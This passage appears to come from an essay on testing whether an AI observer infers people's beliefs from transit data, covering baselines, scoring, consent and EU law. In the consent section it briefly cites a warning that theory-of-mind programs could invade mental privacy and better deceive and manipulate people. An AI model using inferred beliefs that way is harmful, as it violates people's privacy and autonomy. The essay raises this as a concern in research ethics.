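Besides these two predictors, the observer with beliefs would also need to beat a neural network that has no separate representation of beliefs but receives the same information, including past trips, alerts and the times of the closure and announcement. Otherwise, its advantage over the two predictors might come only from having more information.

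The researchers should also score the affected travellers separately, because false beliefs are too rare to have much effect on overall accuracy, as the structured model's results showed. If the test includes equal numbers of the two groups without alerts on Tuesday, a network that gives everyone the average chance of rerouting, 56%, will have an average penalty of 0.69, calculated as for the ToMnet. If the observer's predictions of 90% and 22% are right, its average penalty will be 0.43.

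A good network could learn from earlier closures that people who find an entrance closed avoid it the next day. Thursday morning is therefore the harder test, provided that neither program has trained on an unannounced reopening. An observer that represents beliefs should predict that people will keep avoiding the open station until they learn it has reopened. Thursday afternoon can help rule out a new habit or a liking for the detour, because if belief is the cause, people who receive the reopening alert should return sooner than people who don't.

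The method would fail the test if the network without beliefs predicted the affected travellers just as well at every stage, including Thursday, because the beliefs would then add nothing to prediction. The method would also fail if the observer expected widespread rerouting at 7:45 on Monday, because the observer would be attributing its own knowledge to people who couldn't have had it. A few travellers might hear from friends before 8:00, so the researchers should compare the rate of rerouting with that on an ordinary Monday.

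They should also ask a random sample of travellers afterwards what they knew when they set out. If the observer's estimates matched the answers no better than a guess based on who received alerts, its successful predictions would be weak evidence that it had inferred individual beliefs.

The result of the station test could depend on the amount of earlier data, as it did when researchers compared ways of predicting human drivers. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with one, five and twenty earlier closures. An advantage that appeared only with one closure would still be useful, since cities can't close stations repeatedly to collect training data.

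### Consent and law

Even this modest test would require records of where people live, when they leave home and what they have read. Doering and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use similar methods to predict dissent or illness from people's movements without their knowledge. Langley and colleagues also warn that programs with a better theory of mind could invade people's mental privacy and become better at deceiving and manipulating them.

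Doering and colleagues would judge any use of these methods by whether its predictions, right or wrong, could harm someone, whether that person could seek redress, and whether people generally knew that such inferences might happen. General awareness is a weaker condition than consent, since a traveller may know that a transport operator analyses journeys without having agreed to let it guess what they believe.

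For the station test, volunteers could agree in advance to share their trips and answer occasional surveys, without being told which closure the researchers would study. The researchers could report results only for groups, which would be enough to estimate how many more people would take the subway if they believed it was safe, a use Doering and colleagues suggest. Requiring consent would make the sample less representative, because people who agree to share their location may also be more likely to sign up for alerts. Researchers should still require consent, but be careful about generalising from the results.

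Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It doesn't mention beliefs, goals or mental states in general, so it is narrower than the ban Doering and colleagues describe, which covers systems that infer "emotional or mental state information" in these settings.

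Elsewhere, the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as images of a face. If a program used an employee's route through the building to infer that she thought the canteen was closed, it would be inferring a belief rather than an emotion, and her route is not obviously biometric data. The ban therefore doesn't appear to cover most of the methods described here, though it would come closer to covering a program that inferred from her movements that she was angry.

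Other rules could still apply. The Act classifies some systems for monitoring and evaluating workers as high-risk, which subjects them to requirements but does not ban them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about any identifiable person, so it applies to a named traveller's location history and to anything a program infers from it about her beliefs, even if the inference is wrong.
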